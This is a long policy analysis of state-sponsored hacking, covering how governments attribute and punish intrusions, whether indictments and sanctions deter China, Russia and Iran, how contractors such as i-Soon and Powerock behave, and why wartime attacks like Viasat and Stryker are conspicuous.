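Governments now blame cryptocurrency thieves within days, but they have often taken months to assign blame for spying and sabotage. Criminal charges take longer, because prosecutors need evidence that will persuade a grand jury. For example, prosecutors did not charge the Russian officers who hacked the Democratic National Committee in 2016 until the summer of 2018 (Hinck and Maurer, *Persistent Enforcement*, 2020).

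Governments now name attackers more often, however. RUSI, a British defence think tank, lists three examples from 2025. France publicly blamed Russian military intelligence for the first time in April, Czechia blamed a Chinese group in May, and Singapore attributed operations to Chinese hackers in July.

The theft from the personnel office is unusual because it was one of the most damaging of the decade, yet prosecutors had charged nobody for it when Hinck and Maurer wrote. The US government has tended to treat spying on another government's staff as normal, since its own agencies do the same, and to object only to the theft of trade secrets.

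### Who pays?

The main consequences for states have been expelled diplomats and lost access. After the SolarWinds hack, the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats, and Russia expelled ten Americans in return. In September 2022, Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyberattack on Albanian government systems. Within days it reported another attack and blamed Iran for that too. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) draws on the Albanian case to argue that repeated official blaming could gradually establish a common practice of showing disapproval. That may be true, but Iran doesn't seem to have been deterred in the short run.

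A counter-operation takes away infrastructure the hackers were using. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers in American homes and small offices. But the group then built another network, according to research described by DiMolfetta (2026) in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*. The researchers traced a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. The group lost time and equipment to the FBI's operation, but a well-funded service can replace these.

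Firms are easier to hurt because they need customers and banks. In November 2017 prosecutors unsealed charges against three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company that researchers had linked to the Ministry of State Security. Boyusec disbanded within a month, though its staff may have moved to other companies.

Exclusion from a market could be a much bigger loss, but it can be incomplete. Before Salt Typhoon became public, American regulators had barred Chinese state telephone companies on broader security grounds. In August 2026 a bipartisan House report found that three of them still had equipment and network links in the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that one company's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers.

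A route shows only that traffic crossed a network, so this is weak evidence that the company helped the hackers. Chinese experts made a similar objection before the report came out, telling the state-run Global Times that the claims reflected a misunderstanding of how global communications work (Chen (2026), in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*).

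Individual hackers suffer most when police can arrest them. Karim Baratov, who helped Russian intelligence officers hack Yahoo, was living in Canada and got five years in an American prison. Italy extradited Xu Zewei over the Exchange hack. Hackers who stay in their own country lose little beyond foreign travel and some business abroad, though publicity can also hurt their employers. After Western governments named several Russian military intelligence officers in 2018, the investigative group Bellingcat used a vehicle register to find 305 people who appeared to work for the same service.

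A government can give up even a successful prosecution in negotiations with another state. Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian who hacked an engineering company in Vermont, was arrested in Turkey and extradited to the United States, where he pleaded guilty. President Obama then pardoned him as part of the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

The United States never imposed the heaviest penalties it considered against China for hacking. It threatened sanctions in 2015, considered them again in 2018, and reportedly shelved a plan to sanction the Ministry of State Security in 2025. Even so, the 2015 threat may have been the most effective of these measures.

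### Did the Obama-Xi agreement reduce theft?

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack foreign firms for trade secrets to help their own companies compete, or knowingly back anyone who did. The deal did not cover ordinary spying.

The Americans had been building pressure for more than a year. In May 2014 they indicted five Chinese army officers, their first charges against foreign officials for this kind of hacking. The next month Canada arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers steal aircraft designs. In April 2015 Obama created the legal power to sanction hackers, and a week before Xi's visit he said he was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on the relationship.

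FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) has the best data on what happened to the hacking. The company reviewed nearly three and a half years of activity by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 compromised networks, 182 of them American. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that the number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% and said China appeared to be keeping its promise.

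Those monthly figures count active compromises, not new break-ins. There were only 262 separate compromises in the whole period, so the peak of more than 70 almost certainly included many that had been running for months. Some of the fall may therefore reflect victims removing intruders.

The decline also began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. It began at about the time of the first indictment. MIT Technology Review's *The decline in Chinese cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, pointed to those charges when he discussed the decline. Chinese officials reportedly took Su Bin's arrest even more seriously than the indictment.

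But Xi was reforming the Chinese military in the same years. He wanted central control over its hackers, and his anti-corruption campaign targeted officers who used state resources for their own purposes. Some of the theft had probably been freelance work of this kind. If so, that part would have declined even if the United States had done nothing.

This explanation also has a timing problem. The formal reorganisation, which put the army's hackers under a new Strategic Support Force, came on 31 December 2015. By then active compromises had already dropped below ten a month, according to Lawfare's reading of FireEye's chart. The reorganisation therefore came too late to explain the fall unless units had changed their behaviour in advance, though the anti-corruption campaign started early enough to explain it.

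The hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye could count only what it saw through its customers and investigations, so stealthier hacking would have looked like a decline. It describes one group that replaced many of its tools after a public report in late 2014 and added features to avoid detection. Another stopped attacking American organisations but kept using hacked American servers while attacking targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. At least 13 groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

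By late 2017 researchers were reporting a rise in Chinese theft of trade secrets. Some thought the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men over a 12-year hacking campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems, and officials said China had broken the agreement. Twelve allied governments also condemned Chinese hacking.

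American pressure probably contributed to a real fall in commercial theft, although nobody can separate its effect from that of Xi's reforms. The pressure had some unusual advantages, because Washington asked for one specific change, threatened a penalty that Beijing cared about, and used a state visit as an obvious deadline. Even so, the improvement lasted only about two years.

### The argument over indictments

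In *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, Goldsmith and Williams (2018) extended Goldsmith's long-standing complaint about threats without retaliation to criminal charges, calling the policy a "magnificent failure" based on the public record. They argued that the accused almost never face trial, and that the minor consequences they face can't outweigh commercial gains worth billions. Announcing a theft and then doing little about it also shows other governments that the United States is weak. They acknowledged that charges might be working in combination with tariffs or secret operations, which outsiders can't judge.

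James Lewis, a cyber policy expert, seems to have changed his mind. In November 2015 he said the indictments had "an amazing effect in China". OODA Loop's *Hacking blame games don't work* (2024) reports that by 2024 he thought public blame had no real effect, because hackers "know you're not going to do anything".

Defenders of indictments mostly reply that indictments serve purposes other than deterrence. Bund (2020), in *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, compares the 2014 and 2020 indictments of Chinese army members and concludes that Washington now also aims them at audiences other than China's leaders. Maurer and Hinck (2019) replied soon after Goldsmith and Williams published their article, and developed their reply in *Persistent Enforcement*. They argue that charges can make recruitment harder, give allies something to rally around and define what counts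 as unacceptable. These are reasonable aims, but they don't answer the criticism about deterrence. Hinck and Maurer also conclude that charges don't appear to hurt adversaries enough to make them stop.

There is better evidence that charges disrupt particular hackers. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told CyberScoop that Chinese groups named in indictments had "vanished". At the least, they had to replace their tools, while Russian and Iranian hackers tended to ignore charges and keep working. He also suspected that some of the Chinese hackers had joined unidentified units. In the timing model's terms, such an indictment deprives a team of its tools and methods but doesn't end the state's campaign.

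Punishment can backfire. Russian officers responded to international investigations of Russian doping and the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England by hacking the investigators. Hinck and Maurer also mention an experiment in Israeli day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a small fine, apparently because they began to treat it as a price. A government might similarly see a few indictments as an acceptable consequence of hacking, though findings about parents may not apply to state security agencies.

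Many studies of this question describe penalties but cannot measure their effects. Machtiger (2022) classified every public American indictment of state hackers by the hackers' status, the operation's goal, the target and the crimes charged. The Internet Governance Project's *Are indictments in absentia an effective deterrent for cyber attacks* (2019) counted 39 hacking indictments since 2014, including 14 against state-backed hackers. Hinck and Maurer list 25 sets of charges with some link to a state, so the count depends on the definition used. None of these counts shows what the accused would have done without the charges.

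The evidence on sanctions relies heavily on insiders' opinions. In September 2025 RUSI brought together current and former officials, researchers and security companies, and published their views without names. They thought sanctions had made it harder for North Korea to cash out stolen cryptocurrency and for Iranian hackers to get Western technology, but that Russian officers had sometimes won praise at home for being sanctioned. They also thought sanctions on individual Chinese hackers had done little, but that the wider economic threat made in 2015 had some influence.

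These judgements are plausible and fit the public record, although some participants came from governments that impose the sanctions. The European Union had sanctioned only 17 people and four organisations since 2019, and experts at the meeting had seen little evidence that this had disrupted anyone's finances.

For *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, Hurel and Mott (2025) did a rapid review of the research and consulted experts. They found it unclear whether deterrence had meaningfully reduced the number, scale or severity of attacks. In *The Attribution Dividend*, Bendiek, Bund and Kerttunen (2024) argue that Western governments have already used most of their available sanctions against the main hostile states over other disputes. Both *The Attribution Dividend* and Just Security's *Disrupt, Don’t Indict* favour making each operation harder and more expensive instead.

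### Salt Typhoon and the trade truce

Salt Typhoon gave Washington strong reason to do more. The hackers broke into large American telephone companies and recorded the calls of very senior political figures. They also spent almost a year inside National Guard networks, and the FBI counted victims in more than 80 countries, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*.

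In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company for its direct involvement. Firstpost's *US halts plans to sanction China’s spy agency* reports that a later plan would have covered the Ministry of State Security itself and other contractors. In December 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed current and former officials, wrote that the Trump administration had put this plan on hold to protect a trade truce. Reuters said in *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce* that it could not immediately verify the story and that the White House did not immediately respond.

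Officials might have hesitated because of the truce of 30 October. Under it, the United States agreed not to impose 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, and China agreed to hold off on export licensing for crucial rare-earth minerals and magnets, according to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025). China's rare-earth threat evidently still worked on Washington in 2025, although Axelrod and Iliev thought China had wasted it on Japan in 2010.

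Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) also concluded that the administration cared more about trade with Beijing than about striking back at its hackers. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reported that the administration shelved other restrictions on Chinese technology during the trade détente.

This had happened before. In December 2018, when prosecutors charged the two men over the 12-year campaign, the administration considered adding financial sanctions. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked them because he feared they would derail trade talks, Goldsmith and Williams write, citing the Washington Post. The two episodes suggest that the punishment for a hack depends partly on what else the victim's government wants from the attacker at the time.

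Salt Typhoon apparently continued its operations. Singh (2026), in *US Congress email breach linked to China's 'Salt Typhoon' spy campaign*, reports that in December 2025 investigators found a break-in at email accounts used by staff of several House committees, including the one on China. China denied involvement. The breach is poor evidence that leniency encouraged the intruders, because they could have got in before Washington shelved the sanctions.

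In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for discussing AI incidents. A harsh response from Washington could now damage these arrangements too. The following month the United States still sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing intellectual property, and Beijing protested (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). Sanctions on five companies are much less provocative than sanctions on China's main intelligence service.

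### Operations that never happened

If a Chinese official cancels an intrusion because he fears sanctions, investigators have nothing to find. The ledger contains only operations that went ahead, so it would list only failures of deterrence even if deterrence usually worked.

Noisy operations make the problem worse because the states most likely to accept detection are those that expect a mild response, so the ledger may overrepresent states that are hard to deter. A state that does fear punishment may cancel the operation, or it may run it more quietly and never appear in the ledger. Both would look like a fall in hacking, but in the second case the victim is still attacked.

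Governments also choose whom to punish. If they concentrate on the most active groups, those groups may remain more active than others even after a penalty reduces their activity. A better test would follow similar groups over time when only some of them faced a new threat. The events of 2015 come closest to this, because the threat had a clear date and concerned one kind of theft by one country, but Xi's reforms make the comparison unreliable.

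The record also includes few severe penalties. It suggests fairly strongly that statements, travel bans and criminal charges seldom stop a determined intelligence service. It is a much weaker guide to how China would react if it lost a major export market or its large banks were cut off from the dollar over a hack, because no government has tried either penalty.

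## Do contractors and proxies make state intrusions noisier?

Many of the people who suffered those penalties were not officials. Some worked for private firms that governments pay to hack, and others belonged to outside groups that a government directs or tolerates. Their interests differ from the government's, which may explain why some intrusions were noisier than officials wanted.

An intelligence service that hires a contractor faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. The service (the principal) can't fully observe the work of the contractor (the agent), which may put its own interests first. The service wants useful secrets without a diplomatic row, while the contractor wants its fee and doesn't have to deal with protests from the victim's government. The contractor also competes with other firms, and it can offer whatever one agency doesn't want to another buyer. It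 therefore has an incentive to break into more places than a careful service would choose.

A state that uses contractors or proxies gets more hacking than its own staff could manage and can claim to know nothing about it. But it loses some control over whom the hackers attack and how visibly they do it.

### Who loses the tool?

The timing model suggests that the problem should be worst when the state lends a contractor its tools and replaces them for free. In the ordinary die example, if Persistence is 0.8, Stealth is 0.4 and each use does the state 2 points of diplomatic damage, the state should wait for at least a 4. A contractor who owns the same tool, collects the full value of each theft and suffers none of the damage should attack on a 3 or higher. If the state lends the tool and replaces it for free, the contractor should attack on any roll. In this example, borrowing the tool changes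 the contractor's behaviour more than escaping the diplomatic damage does.

In the Exchange hack, Chinese intelligence officers may have collected the software flaws themselves and passed them to contractors. SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, raises this possibility in *China's Covert Capabilities*. The report offers no direct evidence, but notes that another Chinese bureau allegedly gave malware to its hired hackers.

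Paying contractors by the item also encourages them to use their tools early. A contractor who gets a similar fee for every mailbox has roughly constant stakes, like the card thieves in Axelrod and Iliev's paper, and so has little reason to save a tool for a crisis.

Contractors have their own reasons to stay quiet. If a victim notices the intrusion too early, the contractor can lose access before it has anything to sell, and a contractor that wants to keep selling new email from the same account has to keep its access. So we should expect contractors to hide until they deliver and to care less about detection afterwards. They may also take on too many victims, even if they are careful with each one.

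### The case against Xu Zewei

US court papers describe one contractor's alleged work for Chinese intelligence in unusual detail. A Houston grand jury indicted Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu in November 2023, but the court kept the charges secret until July 2025. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2023) alleges that Xu, a general manager at Shanghai Powerock Network, carried out tasks for the Shanghai State Security Bureau, an arm of the Ministry of State Security, and supervised hacking by other Powerock staff. Zhang worked at another company, Shanghai Firetech.

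The nine counts cover intrusions from February 2020 to June 2021. The first alleged targets were American scientists studying COVID-19. The Justice Department says that on 19 February 2020 Xu told a bureau officer he had broken into the network of a research university in southern Texas. Three days later the officer directed him to the mailboxes of particular virologists and immunologists, and Xu later confirmed that he had their contents.

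From late 2020 the two men allegedly exploited the Exchange flaws. Their victims included a second Texas university and an international law firm, where they searched stolen email for terms such as "Chinese sources" and "MSS", the ministry's initials. The Justice Department says officers supervised this work too.

Italian police arrested Xu at a Milan airport on 3 July 2025, when he arrived for his honeymoon. According to World Journal's *明知被美通緝仍出國？*, his wife said they would never have left China if they had known about the secret warrant. Italy extradited him on 25 April 2026, and China's foreign ministry criticised the decision. The Record reports that Xu denies working for Chinese government hackers and says the Americans have the wrong man. The court scheduled a jury trial for 6 July, according to RIA Novosti's *Обвиняемый в кибершпионаже китаец предстанет перед судом в Хьюстоне* (2026).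 It is unclear whether the trial started on time.

If the allegations are true, Xu was closely supervised, and the dated exchanges show an officer choosing individual mailboxes for him. The Justice Department also describes China's contractors as casting a wide net and selling third parties whatever the government doesn't want, but that description covers the whole industry rather than Xu in particular.

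If Xu's group, Hafnium, made the noise, the Shanghai officers' close supervision makes it harder to blame the contractor for it. SentinelLABS thinks that Hafnium worked stealthily and that less capable groups carried out the mass exploitation. That is hard to reconcile with the FBI's count of Hafnium's victims. If the FBI is right, the officers either accepted a very large campaign or failed to restrain it.

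The charges cover conduct until June 2021, three months after Microsoft exposed the campaign. If the charges are correct, the officers kept working with people whose operation had caused an international scandal. The officers may not have wanted a noisy operation beforehand, but the noise evidently didn't make them end the relationship.

The Shanghai bureau may also have cared less about the scandal than Beijing did. In July 2021 the United States, Britain and the European Union condemned China's conduct, which SentinelLABS says was their first joint condemnation of its hacking. The EU needs unanimity for such statements, and China had previously blocked them by winning over a single member. The bureau gained the stolen mail, but China's diplomats lost this advantage. A principal-agent problem can therefore exist inside a government even without a contractor.

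### What i-Soon sold

In early 2024 somebody leaked internal chats and company records from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company. In March 2025 American prosecutors announced charges against 12 people. Eight had worked for i-Soon, and two were officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. The other two were Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, whom the Justice Department (2025) described as members of the hacking group APT27. Tucker and Kang (2025), in *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*, called some of the accused "mercenary hackers".

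The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* alleges that I-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, some of which operated independently of one another. The company allegedly charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each mailbox it hacked, and more if the customer wanted the contents analysed. It also sold hacking software and trained police officers to do their own hacking. According to the indictment, I-Soon had over 100 employees at times, and its revenue in 2021 was in the tens of millions of dollars.

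Some of the hacking was unsolicited. In 2022 and 2023, i-Soon staff allegedly got into about 200 email addresses at an American religious organisation, then tried to sell access to the ministries. At least one agency became interested and gave further instructions. An official who buys access this way can't have weighed the risk of detection before the break-in. He can only decide whether to reward the firm, although a firm that expects such rewards will probably break in unasked again.

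The evidence is mixed on how much i-Soon cared about avoiding detection. Its first rule for sending deceptive emails was "No batch sending", written three times, because repeated messages are easier to recognise as malicious. Yet in October 2017 its staff allegedly emailed more than a hundred accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and the attempt failed. Perhaps the company wrote the rule later, or its staff ignored it. Prosecutors also allege that employees understood their hacking could lead to American sanctions and charges.

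One of the noisiest attacks took place in December 2016, when a police officer in Chengdu allegedly directed the contractor i-Soon to flood a New York newspaper's website with traffic. The attack temporarily shut down the site, so the newspaper was almost certain to notice. The contractor's incentives can't explain the noise in this case, because a state officer chose this kind of attack.

SentinelLABS places i-Soon at the bottom of China's hacking contractor market, with low-paying contracts and poor morale, and Xu and Zhang among the contractors the government keeps closest. I-Soon often subcontracted to other firms, and Zhou allegedly sold Yin's work through i-Soon. When several firms are involved, an officer who buys stolen email may not know who broke in or how carefully. The 2024 i-Soon leak also shows that a contractor can expose years of work even if its victims notice nothing.

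### Russian and Iranian proxies

Russia's best-documented use of criminals is the 2014 Yahoo breach. In March 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service, and two hackers over the theft of data on at least 500 million accounts. The officers allegedly worked with Alexsey Belan, a criminal already wanted by the FBI, and paid Karim Baratov to break into accounts at other email providers. Prosecutors said Belan also searched users' mail for gift cards and redirected some of Yahoo's search traffic to earn commissions.

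Each of these sidelines gave Yahoo another chance to notice him, but the public learned of the theft only in September 2016. Yahoo was partly responsible for the delay, since American financial regulators later found that its security staff had known within days that Russian hackers had taken the data. We therefore can't learn much from Belan's greed about how long a more open victim would have taken to reveal the breach.

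Hacktivists, who present their hacking as political protest, usually want attention. In January 2024, a group called Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of someone tampering with the controls of water systems in Texas, and a tank overflowed in Muleshoe. Mandiant linked the group to Sandworm that April, and American prosecutors later alleged that Russian military intelligence had founded and funded it. The group had to be noticed to frighten people, and its pretense of independence gave Moscow some deniability.

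Iran has also combined contractors with false personas. In October 2020 American voters received threatening emails that claimed to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group. The emails were meant to attract attention, so the senders needed to hide only their identity, but US officials publicly blamed Iran within two days. A year later prosecutors charged two men who worked for an Iranian company, Emennet Pasargad, and alleged that they had also obtained data on more than 100,000 voters.

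### Are contractors noisier than officers?

States can be noisy with their own staff and quiet with contractors. The table follows the accusers' accounts of who did the hacking.

| Operation | Who did it | How visible it was |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military intelligence | Impossible to miss |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russian intelligence officers | Hidden for months |
| Bybit, 2025 | A North Korean state unit | Hidden until the theft, then obvious |
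| Yahoo, 2014 | Criminals working with Russian officers | Known inside Yahoo early, public after about two years |
| i-Soon, 2016–2023 | A private company | Mostly email theft, with at least one attack that shut a website |
| Salt Typhoon, public in 2024 | Chinese hackers, with at least one contractor directly involved | Almost a year inside National Guard networks |

Some groups are also hard to classify. SentinelLABS says that the state security department in Hubei set up a company, Wuhan XRZ, in 2010 as a front for its operations. In 2024 prosecutors charged seven people linked to the company, and the Justice Department said their group had targeted Americans for over a decade. In another case, the Justice Department's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* identifies three of the four accused as state security officers in Hainan. People who work for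 a front company may have much the same incentives as officers.

A hacking group that has lasted ten years may not have stayed hidden all that time, because hackers whose government won't arrest them can carry on after security companies have noticed them.

The public cases are also a biased sample. Investigators usually learn that a hacker is a contractor only after identifying him, and careless hackers are easier to identify. The quietest contractors may therefore be missing from the record, or appear in it as unidentified state groups. If a government gives contractors the jobs where exposure matters least, their work will look noisy even when they are as careful as anyone else.

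Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would compare contractors and officers who attacked similar targets with similar tools. The cases give some support to a narrower claim, that firms break into more places than the state asked them to when they are paid by the item and free to pick their own targets. Contractors under close supervision, as Xu allegedly was, probably behave more like the officers who direct them.

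### Does deniability survive?

Using contractors did not keep China from being blamed for the Exchange hack. The joint condemnation came four years before prosecutors publicly named Powerock. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese firms linked to Salt Typhoon behind dozens of tech patents* reports that Powerock had already liquidated in April 2021, just over a month after Microsoft blamed Chinese state hackers, and that Xu later worked for other technology companies.

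The Washington think tank FDD (2026) calls Powerock a likely front company, which would make it independent of the state mostly in law rather than in practice. Iran's Emennet Pasargad was also a replaceable name for a business that the US Treasury had sanctioned under an earlier name in 2019.

Naming a firm doesn't reveal everything it did. SentinelLABS found that Shanghai Firetech had sought patents on more than ten intrusive data-collection tools, including one for recovering files from Apple computers remotely. Nobody had reported Hafnium using such a tool. The company may have used it in campaigns that investigators track under other names, or may never have used it against anyone.

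The state can still deny that it ordered a particular intrusion, and that denial is harder to disprove because contractors sometimes hack first and look for a buyer later. Denial may do little to prevent sanctions, since accusers can punish a government for tolerating the hackers. But a contractor's noisy operation is weaker evidence that the state accepted detection in advance, because the contractor may have acted without orders.

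## Do crisis and war make states care less about exposure?

Governments sometimes order noisy operations themselves, and a crisis or a war gives them more reason to, partly because the stakes are higher. In the timing model, a state should save its best tools for rare events such as war. Access to an air-defence network is worth far more on the night of an air raid than in an ordinary week.

The access may also soon become useless. The enemy might disconnect its networks or change its routines, or a bomb might destroy the computers. Diplomatic penalties deter much less once relations have broken down, because the diplomats have already been expelled.

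Other operations are signals that the state wants people to notice, perhaps to frighten the enemy or show its own public that it is hitting back.

If states accept detection more often because the stakes are rising or their access is shrinking, operations that accept detection should peak around the start of a war. If the reason is that exposure brings weaker penalties, the increase should last as long as the hostility does. If a state wants attention, we would expect it to arrange for someone to claim credit.

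### Saudi Aramco, 2012

In August 2012, soon after Stuxnet came to light, Iran attacked the Saudi oil company Aramco. The malware spread to 30,000 workstations, according to Axelrod and Iliev, but couldn't reach the company's critical infrastructure, which ran on isolated networks. Aramco noticed the attack promptly and cleaned up within four days. Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, still called the attack the most destructive the private sector had seen.

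Axelrod and Iliev infer from mistakes in the attackers' program that Iran rushed to make a point, but inexperienced programmers also make mistakes. The stakes are partly inferred from Iran's behaviour, so the case isn't a good test of whether high stakes caused that behaviour.

### Ukraine, 2022

Russia's attacks on Ukraine have firmer dates and attribution. On 13 January 2022, six weeks before the invasion, hackers attacked Ukrainian government websites and planted WhisperGate, a wiper (malware that destroys data). The Herald reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that Russian military intelligence was almost certainly involved. On 23 February, ESET found another wiper on hundreds of Ukrainian machines. One copy had a creation date of 28 December, which suggests about two months of preparation.

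The next day, an hour before the invasion, Russian government hackers attacked a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's army used the network for command and control and immediately lost communications, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022). Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* says the attack also affected wind farms in central Europe. Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia on 10 May, about two and a half months later.

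The timing of the Viasat hack is good evidence that a state will give up its access to a network when the stakes are highest. Russia had most to gain from cutting Ukraine's communications in the first hours of the invasion, before the Ukrainian army could switch to other systems. Being blamed for the hack could add little to the sanctions Russia faced for invading. But outsiders have had to infer even the hack's military purpose. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case file from a NATO-affiliated research centre, cites experts who thought the attackers could have been targeting military command. The damage in the rest of Europe might reflect indifference, or the poor control that Maschmeyer's theory predicts for large attacks.

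The January attack fits less well. Western governments were still negotiating with Moscow, so Russia had more to lose from being blamed. The hackers also left messages on the websites telling Ukrainians to "be afraid and expect the worst", which looks like intimidation.

### Iranian banks and a cryptocurrency exchange, 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. Four days later, the hacking group Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed the data of Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank that handles soldiers' pay. NDTV's *Suspected Israeli Hackers Claim To Destroy Data At Iran's Bank Sepah* noted that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the claim.

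A month later an engineer at an Iranian banking software firm said that Sepah's main data centre and its backup had both failed, and that Pasargad, another large bank, had also lost data. He said Sepah had fully recovered by 27 June, according to Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025). But the same report, published on 19 July, says that both banks' online services and cash machines had barely worked until shortly before then, so he may have been describing only the core systems.

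The group also took more than $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and made it unspendable, whereas North Korea's hackers would have spent months laundering it. Weiss (2025), in *Pro-Israel group hacks Iranian crypto exchange for $90 million*, explains that the hackers sent the coins to addresses containing an insult to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Finding the keys to addresses with such a long phrase would take an impossible amount of computing power, so the hackers could not have spent the coins themselves. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the tracing company Elliptic's conclusion that they did this to send a political message.

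An Elliptic researcher told Weiss that Predatory Sparrow had repeatedly been linked to Israeli operatives, though this is not a formal attribution. If Israel was responsible, it had little to fear diplomatically from Iran, which was already firing missiles at it. But the group had also attacked Iran's fuel infrastructure before the war, so the war can't be the only reason it attacks so conspicuously.

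### Stryker, 2026

The best-documented case from the 2026 hostilities is an attack on Stryker, a medical technology company in Michigan. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. On 11 March hackers used Stryker's remote-management system to erase company devices in several countries. The operators of a website, using the name Handala, claimed credit and called the attack retaliation. Eight days later the Justice Department announced that it had seized this site and three others, and said that Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security had been using them.

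Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describes disruption to orders, manufacturing and shipping, and says some procedures needing personalised implants had to be rescheduled. Prosecutors said the attack had in some cases interfered with emergency care in Maryland, according to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence*. Stryker later told regulators that the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter earnings, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

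The Record reports more than 200,000 affected devices, while The Cipher Brief's *Iran's Digital War Machine Targeting U.S. Infrastructure* reports nearly 80,000 Windows devices. The smaller figure may leave out phones and other equipment. But the larger figure may have originally come from the hackers, since it also appears in Tehran Times' *Handala’s digital storm topples US-Israeli cyber supremacy*, an article celebrating the attack.

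Iran's hackers plainly wanted people to notice. *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Iran values such attacks mainly as symbols and that they do little to change the course of the war. Even so, the ministry hid behind an invented activist group, and Stryker's investigators found that the intruders had concealed their activity while inside the network. They seem to have wanted to be detected only once it was too late to stop them.

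The seizures did little to silence Handala, whose website was back a day later, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026). But Israeli officials claimed that airstrikes had killed several of the Iranian leaders behind the group, so war can also make the consequences much worse for the people involved.

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits.

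| Operation | High stakes | Access about to lose value | Few diplomatic penalties left | Wanted attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco, 2012 | Presumed | No sign | Partly | Probably |
| WhisperGate, January 2022 | Yes | No sign | No | Probably |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Yes | Probably | Yes | No sign |
| Sepah and Nobitex, 2025 | Yes | No sign | Yes, if Israel did it | Yes |
| Stryker, 2026 | Yes | No sign | Mostly | Yes |

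High stakes could explain every case in the table, but almost any target looks important during a war. A wish for attention could explain four of the five cases, and two of those four attacks happened before any open war between the countries involved.

### Access placed in advance

A state that wants to do serious damage in a crisis usually has to break in long before, because the most serious effects usually depend on months or years of preparation, according to the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. Hackers who start after the war has begun face defenders who are already looking for them, and a single detection can undo much of their progress. The state therefore has to hide its preparation even if the final attack will be obvious.

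Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that American officials accuse of preparing sabotage, is the best-known suspected example. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years and was preparing for a major crisis or conflict. In the timing model, such access has high Persistence, but using it to shut down a water system would reveal it at once, so its owner should save it for something as important as a war over Taiwan.

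The agencies inferred the plan for sabotage, partly from the group's choice of targets, which made little sense for ordinary spying. No public evidence shows that the group has disrupted anything, and China denies responsibility. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that at a private meeting in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans there took this as a tacit admission and a warning. If they were right, the access was still useful to China after the United States had detected it.

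In July 2022, Iranian hackers who had been inside the Albanian government's networks for over a year gave up that access by knocking services offline, shortly before a conference that an Iranian dissident group planned to attend. Albania and Iran weren't at war and still had diplomatic relations to lose, but Tehran seems to have thought the conference important enough to justify the attack.

### Spies who stay quiet in wartime

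Israel had access to Tehran's traffic cameras for years before the 2026 war, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*. It used them to follow the bodyguards of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, before killing him in the opening strikes. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, thought this was probably the most influential cyber operation of the war. It was also very covert, and a state in a serious conflict has more reason than usual to keep a source like this secret until it is needed.

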